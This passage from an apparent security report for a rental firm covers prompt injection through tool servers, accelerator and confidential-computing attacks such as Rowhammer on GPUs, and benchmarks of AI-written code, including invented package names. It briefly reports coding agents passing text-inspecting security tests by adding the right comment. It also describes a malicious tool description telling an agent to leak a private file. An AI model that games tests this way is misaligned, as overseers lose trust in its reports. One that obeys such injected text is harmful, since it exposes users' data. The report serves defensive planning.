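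Whoever runs the server can therefore insert text into the model's context before the agent uses any tool. A malicious description might contain an instruction to include the contents of a private file in every request. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify such components as a supply-chain risk because agents can connect to them at runtime, after any review of the original application.

Authentication has to work in both directions. The application should verify that the server is genuine, and the server should verify which user and agent are making the request, so that it returns only what they may see. Each access token (a temporary digital pass) should work on only one server. Otherwise, a malicious calendar server could use the token it receives to open accounts held on another server.

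A properly authenticated server can still deliver an attack, for example when a genuine mail server returns a hostile email. Tarnwick should therefore vet each server before connecting it:

- Find out who maintains it, and read the tool descriptions as well as the code.
- Install a fixed version, and stop using it until someone has reviewed any change to the code or the descriptions.
- Enable only the tools that the agent needs.
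- Run it in a sandbox with access to only the necessary files and network addresses.
- Keep servers that read strangers' text out of sessions that can reach private files and send data out.

A firm that uses a server hosted by someone else can't pin the version or read the code that is running. But it can compare the tool descriptions with the approved ones each time it connects, and limit what the server's token can access.

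### Can developers remove prompt injection?

David C thinks developers can contain prompt injection but may never eliminate it. Training a model to prioritize some instructions over others only changes how likely it is to follow each one, whereas the fix for SQL injection works whatever text a user enters.

The adaptive attacks support this. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions that appear in a separate data section, which is close to the boundary that David C says is missing. The attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a similar problem, images designed to fool classifiers, remains unsolved after more than a decade of research. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

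The main evidence on the other side, reported in that article's headline, is that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a real improvement, and it weakens any claim that training cannot help. But if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Attackers will also look for whatever the test left out, so their attacks won't be a random sample. As Nasr and colleagues point out, an experiment in which no attack succeeds has only failed to show that the defence is broken.

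Developers can "contain" the problem only in part. A fixed plan can rule out some consequences, such as a payment that isn't in the plan, but it can't stop a false invoice from changing the amount of a payment that is. CaMeL's protection also depends on how good the firm's written policy is. A future model that kept instructions and data truly separate would undermine David C's argument, but companies have to secure the models they have now.

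David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Tarnwick can accept that risk for drafting replies and sorting repair requests, since staff can correct a bad draft. For payments, an ordinary program should match each invoice to a booked job and an approved bank account, and a manager should release the money.

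## Hardening servers, accelerators and clusters: laboratory attacks and measured costs

Limiting what Tarnwick's assistant may do doesn't protect the firm from someone who takes over the assistant's server. Most server hardening is ordinary security work. The recent laboratory attacks target AI hardware, especially accelerator memory and the chips that confidential computing relies on.

### The layers of a cluster

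A large developer joins thousands of servers into a cluster. Tarnwick rents one server, but the company it rents from runs a cluster too.

| Layer | What it does | Main hardening measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Do the model's arithmetic | Turn on error correction, and don't share one accelerator between customers who distrust each other |
| Host | Runs the operating system and the accelerator's driver | Start only signed software, and patch the driver as well as the operating system |
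| Containers | Package each program with the files it needs | Run them without administrator rights, from signed images |
| Scheduler | Assigns jobs to servers | Limit who can start jobs, and reject jobs that request excessive privileges |
| Storage | Holds weights, data and logs | Encrypt it, and let each job open only its own files |
| Management network | Lets staff restart and configure servers | Keep it separate from the network that jobs use |

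The management network needs particular care because each server has a controller that can restart the server or replace its firmware even when the operating system is off. An attacker who reaches that controller can bypass the operating system's defences. Management software also needs patches. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for managing the fast links between servers.

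Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes how OpenAI combined such measures in 2024. The company used Kubernetes, a common scheduler, with rules limiting what each user could do and which jobs the cluster would accept. Another system gave researchers access that expired after a set time. OpenAI kept passwords and keys in a key management service.

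That last measure matters because engineers often put passwords in a job's settings, which any code in the job can read. A job can instead prove its identity to the key service and receive a credential that expires in, say, an hour. An intruder who copies the credential has little time to use it, although one who stays inside the job can request another.

Inference servers, which run the model and answer requests, should stay off the public internet. Popular inference programs such as vLLM and Ollama don't require a password by default, so anyone who can reach one can use the model. Tarnwick should put its server on a private network behind a gateway that verifies users and limits their requests. Scans regularly find servers without this protection.

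### Isolating untrusted code

Tarnwick's coding agent writes programs and runs them without anyone reading them first. The damage a bad program can do depends on what its sandbox shares with the host, above all the kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Sandbox | How it works | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel keeps each program's files and processes apart | The whole kernel, which accepts more than 300 kinds of request | Very little |
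| User-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor | An ordinary program stands in for the kernel and answers most requests itself | The kernel, but through far fewer kinds of request | Slower file and network operations, and some software won't run |
| Virtual machine | The code gets a kernel of its own | The hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the hardware | More memory and a slower start |

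A flaw in the host's kernel can let code escape a container. To escape a virtual machine, an attacker usually has to take over its kernel and then exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, which is a much smaller target than the host's kernel. The overhead of virtual machines has also fallen. Amazon's Firecracker, a stripped-down hypervisor, can start one in about an eighth of a second.

Accelerators weaken all three kinds of sandbox. A program in a container uses the host's accelerator driver, a large piece of privileged software, and gVisor passes many accelerator requests on to the same driver. A virtual machine can have an accelerator to itself and run its own copy of the driver, but then nobody else can use that accelerator. Most code that an agent writes for a website doesn't need an accelerator, so Tarnwick can run it in a virtual machine without one. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes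 for code that models generate, according to SecurityWeek.

### An escape through NVIDIA's container toolkit

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to accelerators. Wiz called it NVIDIAScape. The attack worked as follows:

1. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host, outside the container and with administrator rights.
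2. The helper took on settings from the container's image, the package of files that the customer supplies. One of these settings tells Linux to load an extra code library into a program before it runs.
3. The attacker put a malicious library in the image and set that setting to point to it.
4. The helper loaded the library, so the attacker's code ran on the host as administrator.

Wiz exploited a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit with only a three-line Dockerfile. On a cloud service that runs different customers' containers on shared machines, a malicious customer could have used the flaw to reach other customers' data and models. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, and operators who couldn't update could turn off the vulnerable helper.

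In this attack, the kernel's separation between containers worked as designed, but a privileged helper trusted a file from the customer. Any cluster has many such helpers. If each customer's containers had run inside that customer's own virtual machine, the attacker would have gained administrator rights only on a machine they were already renting. This is the best argument for using virtual machines to isolate customers and containers only to package software.

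### Flipping bits in an accelerator's memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. Reading one row of cells repeatedly makes charge leak from the neighbouring rows, and a bit there may flip. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have used it against computers' main memory for more than a decade.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits with Rowhammer in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction turned off. They produced only eight flips, but a single flip cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. Those classifiers stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

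In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take over the machine. Each program on an accelerator has a page table, which translates the addresses the program uses into physical locations in memory. The researchers arranged the memory so that a flip changed an entry in their own program's table to point to another part of the table. Their program could then rewrite its own translations and read or change anything in the accelerator's memory. They extracted cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero by altering one instruction in a shared NVIDIA library.

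They went on to gain administrator control of the host. Many servers have an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach bypassed it by corrupting data that the accelerator is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver trusts. Two other teams published takeovers at about the same time, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*, but theirs worked only with the IOMMU turned off.

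NVIDIA advised turning on error correction, which stores a check byte with every 16 bytes of data so that the card can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, because the code relies partly on whether the number of flips is odd or even. The card then changes the wrong bit and continues running. Earlier attacks flipped too few bits for this to matter.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction off, about 150 times the 758 from the best earlier attack. The paper's headline range of 500 to 23,500 times compares its most vulnerable card, an A5000, with earlier results on an A6000. Older attacks devoted much of their effort to decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in protection against hammering. *GPUThor* found that this protection acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals,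 so its attack could read the rows next to the target 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

With error correction on, four banks (sections) of the A6000's memory produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired wrongly. Each detected error stops every job on the card until someone resets it. An attacker can cause one about every t = 1.02 hours, and a cloud provider may need r = 0.3 hours to recover, so the card is unavailable for

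r / (t + r) = 0.3 / 1.32 ≈ 23%

of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

The researchers also gained administrator control with error correction on. After a detected error, the accelerator keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. The wrongly repaired error let them succeed with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The result against both defences depends on one error on one card, so it proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how many cards are vulnerable. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports takeovers on four models of card with error correction on, but the researchers could turn it on only for the A6000, because they rented the others.

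NVIDIA's new advice is to combine error correction with an IOMMU, watch for errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers. Updating the driver doesn't remove the flaw. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for repaired errors largely stops after a few thousand, so error counts are an imperfect warning sign. A lasting fix needs new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is read.

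GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested cards with HBM, the memory in most data centre accelerators. This is reassuring for companies that train the largest models, but error correction on the A6000 had also withstood every attack until someone found a better attack pattern. Tarnwick should ask which card it is renting and whether error correction is on. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers left error correction off by default, probably because it can slow a card by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory.

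### How confidential computing works

Error correction and virtual machines protect customers from each other. Confidential computing is meant to protect them from the company that owns the machine as well. For a server with an accelerator, the process has four steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** Before the processor and the accelerator run each piece of their start-up software, they compute its hash and add it to a running record. The record works like the chained ledger for training data, so changing one piece changes the final value.
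2. **Attestation.** The model's owner sends a random number. The chips return signed reports containing that number and their records, using keys that the manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. **Release of the key.** The owner's key service checks the signatures and compares the records with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only the attested virtual machine can open it.
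4. **Decryption inside the chips.** The protected virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator, and the accelerator decrypts them on arrival. Someone who taps the connection sees only encrypted data.

The accelerator's memory holds the weights unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the hardware restricts which programs can read this memory instead of encrypting it, because encryption would slow every calculation. They add that the protection covers connections between accelerators only within one maker's system. Ordinary network links between racks need separate encryption, and one server without confidential computing leaves a gap in the whole group's protection.

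Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may have flaws. An assistant inside a perfect enclave will still obey a malicious email.

### What confidential computing costs

Encryption slows the transfer of data to and from the accelerator, while the arithmetic inside runs at normal speed. If a job spends a share f of its time on transfers, and encryption makes them take k times as long, the job takes longer by

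f × (k − 1)

If transfers take 2% of a job's running time and encryption makes them take four times as long, the job takes 6% longer. Loading a model is nearly all transfer, so encryption slows start-up the most.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed most typical language model requests on an H100 by less than 7%, and large models with long inputs by close to zero. The team worked with Phala Network, which sells confidential computing. Jain and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative, quote 10–20% from earlier work. Both figures could be right for different jobs, since a small model with short answers spends more of its time on data transfers. NVIDIA claims nearly unchanged speed on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Buyers should measure their own workloads, but slowdowns this small no longer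 explain on their own why most companies do without confidential computing.

### Physical attacks and what vendors exclude

Physical attacks are a more serious objection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They spent less than $1,000 to build an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and records everything that passes between them.

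The data they recorded was encrypted, but Intel and AMD's memory encryption always produces the same result for the same value at the same address, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. The researchers watched an Intel processor make signatures and from this worked out the secret key that signs its attestation reports. An attacker with that key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used forged reports to defeat confidential computing on NVIDIA accelerators without breaking the accelerators themselves. On an AMD server, they recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor holds.

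Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop attacks of this kind. NVIDIA leaves HBM unencrypted partly because it sits in the same package as the processor, out of reach of ordinary probes. Vendors also don't promise that a protected program will keep running, since whoever owns the machine can unplug it. These exclusions make sense for a customer worried about a dishonest administrator or a hacked hypervisor, but are a poor fit for one worried about the data centre's owner or a state that can send technicians into the building.

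| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers achieved | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape (2025) | To run their own container image | Administrator control of the host | Updating the toolkit, and a virtual machine for each customer |
| GPUHammer (2025) | To run ordinary code on a card that shares memory with the victim | Ruined a model's accuracy | Error correction |
| GPUBreach (2026) | To run ordinary code on the card | Control of the host, and copies of keys and weights | Error correction |
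| GDDRHammer (2026) | The same, with the IOMMU off | Control of the host | IOMMU and error correction |
| GPUThor (2026) | The same, plus days of preparation if error correction is on | Crashes, and control of the host | No sharing of cards, IOMMU, and eventually new memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a $50 interposer for older DDR4 memory | Read protected memory on Intel servers and defeated AMD's attestation | Physical security |
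| WireTap (2025) | Physical access and an interposer for DDR4 memory | Intel attestation key | Physical security |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, administrator rights and an interposer for DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD | Physical security, and memory encryption that never repeats |

A key service can reduce the damage by accepting reports only from chips it knows are in a guarded building. It would then reject a report forged with a key from someone else's machine. The owner still has to trust whoever guards the building, so confidential computing adds to physical security but can't replace it.

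### Hiding how weights lie in memory

CloakLM is designed to make stolen memory useless to a thief, and it requires no special hardware. Inference software normally stores a model's weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the raw memory can see where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across two-megabyte pages and periodically moves the pages. It also fills the connection to the accelerator with harmless traffic, which leaves a thief less bandwidth for copying.

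Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S cards with three open-weight models. In the two configurations they measured, it cut the share of memory in unbroken stretches from over 90% to below 3%. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. They simulated the attack of tapping the connection because they had no device for it. They also describe the cards' memory as HBM, although the L40S uses GDDR6.

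The attack they used tries different orders of the pages until the model gives a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, so this attack was bound to fail. A more capable attacker would compare the pages with each other, only 496 pairs in this case, and join those whose numbers fit together. If the victim has fine-tuned a public model, the task is even easier, because each stolen page will closely resemble one page of the original. CloakLM would therefore give Tarnwick little protection.

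Jain and colleagues claim only that CloakLM makes theft harder, and they assume that the host's software can be trusted. CloakLM did not measurably slow requests in their tests. They call the overhead of moving pages every 1,000 steps negligible, but one shuffle took 1.6 to 3 seconds. If a step takes 30 milliseconds and the service has to pause for the shuffle, the delay is at least 5%. CloakLM adds little overhead, but nobody should count it as a substitute for encryption until independent attackers have tried to beat it.

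### Releasing weights only to approved machines

Some customers want to run a developer's secret model on their own servers. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest for this purpose in September 2026. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key service releases the decryption key only to hardware whose attestation meets them. The developer can later withdraw access.

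The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration instead runs the key service and the model's side as one ordinary program, with invented hardware reports and a placeholder key. All 91 tests pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the machines it plans to use.

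The harder problem is that the customer owns the hardware. Confidential computing usually protects a customer from a cloud company that has little to gain from opening its own servers. Here the customer is the possible thief, and it has the machine in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack it with an interposer. A key extracted from a chip produces valid signatures, a limit that OPAQUE acknowledges. Withdrawing access doesn't help once the customer has copied the decrypted weights. The standard is useful for enforcing a contract with a basically honest customer and for proving that the weights stayed in an agreed country or data centre, but it gives weak protection against a customer determined to steal the model.

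Specialised hardware might eventually solve this. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth among their most important priorities, and confidential computing fourth. Banks already keep signing keys in devices that use a key without revealing it and erase it if someone opens the case. But a key takes up a few dozen bytes, while a module for a leading model would have to hold terabytes and either contain the accelerators or connect to them securely. Engineers would also need to be able to cool and repair it. Gekker and colleagues list the module as something to design and build, so developers can't rely on it yet.

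### OpenAI's six measures from 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which proposed six measures for protecting advanced models. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI was working to implement them. By December 2026 progress was uneven.

| Measure | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trusted computing for accelerators | On sale, but attackers with physical access can forge attestation |
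| Guaranteed isolation of networks and customers | Available to customers who pay for separate machines, but not guaranteed on a shared card that is open to Rowhammer |
| Better operational and physical security for data centres | Ordinary controls are common, while SL5 designs are still prototypes |
| Audit and compliance programmes for AI | ETSI has a finished standard, and NIST's guidance for AI data centres is a draft |
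| AI for cyber defence | In use, for example in Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | Continuing, with no point at which it is finished |

The proposal for accelerators is the furthest along commercially. In 2024 OpenAI proposed that weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and companies can now buy hardware that does this. They can't yet buy hardware that keeps the weights secret from an attacker with physical access, simple tools and enough time.

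## Controls on AI-generated code: benchmarks and user studies

However well Tarnwick protects its server, the tenant portal runs whatever code the coding agent wrote for it. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that lists the repairs reported for a flat, and the agent writes this:

```
def find_repairs(db, flat):
    query = "SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE flat = '" + flat + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
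```

A tenant who types 6 sees the repairs for Flat 6, so the function works. But a visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` changes the query itself. The database now looks for rows where the flat is x or where 1 equals 1, and returns every repair on record. The usual fix is to send the typed text separately from the command:

```
def find_repairs(db, flat):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE flat = ?", (flat,))
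```

Both versions give an honest tenant the same answer, so a test with normal input can't tell them apart.

The repaired function still has a flaw, because the tenant of Flat 6 can type 7 and read a neighbour's repairs. To prevent this, the function has to use the identity from the tenant's login and ignore what they type:

```
def find_repairs(db, user):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE tenant_id = ?", (user.id,))
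```

A careful programmer can spot the unsafe query by reading one line. They would notice the missing access check only if they knew that tenants may see just their own repairs, a rule the engineer never mentioned. Current models are much better at avoiding flaws like the unsafe query than at avoiding flaws that depend on an unstated rule.

### Early studies of assistants and their users

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 programming scenarios in which a known kind of flaw was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

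That experiment did not include programmers, who might have noticed the flaws. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Among them, people who trusted the assistant less and reworked their requests more tended to write more secure code.

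Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in *Lost at C*, in which 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. The tasks may explain the difference, since Perry's included encryption and database queries, where an answer can look right and still be unsafe. Both experiments were small and used models that companies have since replaced. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found may matter more today, because people now accept much larger pieces of code.

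### Benchmarks of coding agents

Most recent benchmarks start from a vulnerability that a real software project once had and later fixed. The designers delete the affected code and ask an agent to rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. They then run hidden functional tests, which check that the feature works, and hidden security tests, which check for the flaw. Before accepting a task, they confirm that the old vulnerable code passes only the functional tests and that the repaired code passes both sets. The main score counts only code that passes both, because a program that does nothing would pass the security tests.

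*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing what software should do and accepting the code with little or no review. The agent that completed the most tasks wrote working code for 57.0% of them, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

*BAXBENCH* (2025) tests models on building the server side of web applications. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and testers run real attacks on the resulting code. The best models of early 2025 produced working code for about 60% of tasks and working, secure code for about 35%.

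*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder and broader test. It covers 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and sets three tasks for each, in which the agent rewrites a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, and it wrote secure code in all three tasks for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

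Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs new models on an extended version of SusVibes. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) contain the company's latest results. The last column of the table shows the share of working code that is also secure.

| Source | Model and agent software | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
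|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Compagna | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Compagna | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Compagna | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Compagna | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |

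Models have clearly improved on the SusVibes tasks since 2025, though more than half of the working code from the best ones still contains the flaw. The top models' scores are too close to rank them. The percentages fit a total of 179 scored tasks, so Fable 5.1 beat Astra by about six tasks. Endor Labs' two posts give Fable 5.1's score as 37.4% and 36.9%, a difference of about one task.

The agent software also affects how often a model writes secure code. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote secure code for 20.7% of tasks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and for 14.5% in Claude Code. A firm that chooses a model from benchmark results should check that the test used the agent software it plans to use.

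Veracode, which sells code-scanning services, has tested more than 100 models on 80 short coding tasks that can each be done in a safe or an unsafe way. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) gives a 45% failure rate for Veracode's first report. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate at 56%, up from 55%, with GPT-5.5 best at 68%. Veracode concludes that security has stalled, but an average over changing sets of models can stay flat while the best ones improve. The report also gives averages of 53% for large models and 51% for smaller ones, which can't combine to give 56% unless the averages cover different sets of models. Veracode's other score checks only whether the code has valid syntax, so its tests don't show how much of the secure code works.

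### Why the scores differ so much

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts on 48 tasks, a far better result than in any of these benchmarks. The model is different, but the choice of tasks probably explains more of the gap, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities in large projects, with fixes that touched many files and lines.

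Benchmark designers also choose places where human programmers made a mistake. A low score therefore means that agents often repeat known mistakes where security matters. A score of 25% doesn't mean that 75% of ordinary agent-written code is vulnerable, because most functions never handle untrusted input or secrets.

Models make some of these mistakes because they have memorised vulnerable code. Security experts working with Wu examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. Models can also recall the published fix, which inflates their scores. Endor Labs removes solutions that it judges an agent recalled or looked up. This cut Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%, but Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. A language model helps judge each case, so the adjusted scores are less certain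 than the raw ones.

Results also vary widely by type of flaw. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents wrote working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. The rate was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for code that might expose private information. A programmer can prevent many memory errors by checking a length, but protecting private information requires knowing who is entitled to see it. In Veracode's tests, models avoided SQL injection in 83% of cases but cross-site scripting, in which a page runs code that another visitor supplied, in 15%.

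Tarnwick's reviewers should therefore spend less time looking for badly built queries, which a scanner can find, and more time checking who can see each record.

### Experiments with developers

Recent experiments with developers mostly measure outcomes other than security, such as speed and how easily code can be changed. He et al., whose study of one software company appears in the first section, summarise several. In randomised trials, developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, but the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that they were 19% slower with it. Another controlled experiment found that code written with AI's help was no harder for later developers to change.

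The speed results disagree partly because the work differed. A developer starting a small, self-contained task can use a model's answer almost at once, but one who knows a large project well may spend longer explaining the task and correcting the answer than they would have spent writing the code themselves.

These results are consistent with the benchmarks, because a developer can finish quickly and write tidy code that still shows one tenant another's rent account. In the benchmarks, an agent also gets one attempt with nobody to correct it, which is realistic for vibe coding but too pessimistic for a team with a skilled reviewer. A better guide for such a team than either the benchmarks or these results would be a study in which professional developers used a 2026 agent and researchers then attacked the finished software.

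### Invented packages

Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish in a public registry. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. It generates package names as it generates any other text, and the model itself doesn't check the registry, so it may produce a name such as `rent-csv-tools` because it resembles real ones.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. When they repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions.

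This consistency helps attackers. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how they can query popular models at scale, collect the package names that recur, and register them. A developer who tries to install an unregistered package gets an error message, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. In 2024, Lasso Security reported that an empty package it had registered under one such name received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some downloads of any package are automated, so this is an imperfect count of the people who would have been at risk.

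Later studies confirm the problem but mostly cover small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models were invented. One model with 1.5 billion weights produced 100,896 package names, 48,330 of them invented. Wrongly counting modules that come with Python as invented packages raises the overall rate to 32.3%.

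In the language Go, a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that models invented more than half of the addresses they gave for packages on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. An attacker can claim many of the invented addresses by opening an account and creating a project with the right name.

Retrieval cut the share of invented names in the eight-model study from 24.7% to 11.5%. Always choosing the most likely next token reduced it to 19.3%, but a method called DoLa raised it to 32.3%. Even retrieval left too many invented names to be reliable.

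An allow-list is more dependable because it works regardless of what the model writes. Tarnwick can run a small private registry of engineer-approved packages and let the coding agent install only from there. A package name the model invents then fails to install, even if an attacker has registered it publicly. This delays the agent whenever it needs a new package. A later version of an approved package can also be malicious, so the list should fix versions as well as names.

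Checking that a package exists is not enough, since an attacker's package exists too. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have learned about it. For the same reason, an engineer deciding what to approve has particular cause for suspicion if a package is newer than the model's training data and the agent recommended it without looking it up.

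### Asking for secure code

The simplest control is to ask for secure code in the prompt. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The added sentence had little effect on whether the code worked, and it barely helped with flaws that expose private information.

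Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in older models, probably because their standard prompt already included a general security reminder. Also telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid raised its secure score from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking it to identify the likely risks itself raised the score to 14.5%, but the share of tasks with working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports a similar trade-off for Sonnet 5.5. A security prompt raised the model's combined score by only 1.2 points because more of its programs stopped working.

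Tarnwick should include the reminder because it takes no effort. It should also state its own rules, such as "a tenant may read only their own records", because models lack this information when they get access control wrong. None of these experiments tested the effect of stating such rules.

### Scanners, tests and a second model

Static analysis, which inspects code for flaws without running it, can give an agent more specific feedback. The agent writes the code, the scanner lists suspicious lines, and the agent revises them until the warnings stop. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, and the share of Python programs with security warnings fell from over 40% to 13% within ten rounds. The same scanner supplied the feedback and the score, so the model may have removed warnings without improving security to the same extent.

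Wu and colleagues encountered an extreme case of that problem. Many of the tests they inherited inspected the code's text instead of running it, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. A scanner is still good at finding patterns such as the unsafe query at the start of this section, but it won't find the missing access check unless someone writes a rule for it.

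Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys that a developer or agent has left in code. The scanner searches for the key formats that cloud companies use and for long strings that look random, so it usually misses a password that is an ordinary word. It should run before code leaves the developer's machine, because a key deleted later stays in the project's history and the firm must then cancel it. The next section covers scans that measure how often real repositories contain secrets.

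Tests can catch flaws that scanners miss, if someone thinks of the attack. In one of Wu's tasks, an agent running Kimi K3 had to import archives containing YAML, a common text format for settings. It wrote 33 checks of whether the import worked, but none used a malicious file. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used a loading function that lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. Tarnwick could write one test that logs in as the tenant of Flat 6, requests every other tenant's records and checks that each request is refused. Running it on every new page would prevent the agent from reintroducing the portal's worst flaw unnoticed.

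Wu and colleagues infer from their benchmark that having a second model review the first model's code would also help, which is plausible but untested. At least one of the six agents they tested wrote secure code for 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. The 44.0% assumes that someone always picks the secure version.

*In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports that the data company Appen tested how well 21 models find flaws, and the best missed nearly four in ten of 141 flaws that people had verified. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* also describes SecGent, a system that has a model evaluate its own code. SecGent raised Sonnet 5.5's combined score from 86.7% to 93.3%, more than the security prompt did. Its designers ran that comparison themselves, on only 48 tasks, so others need to repeat it.

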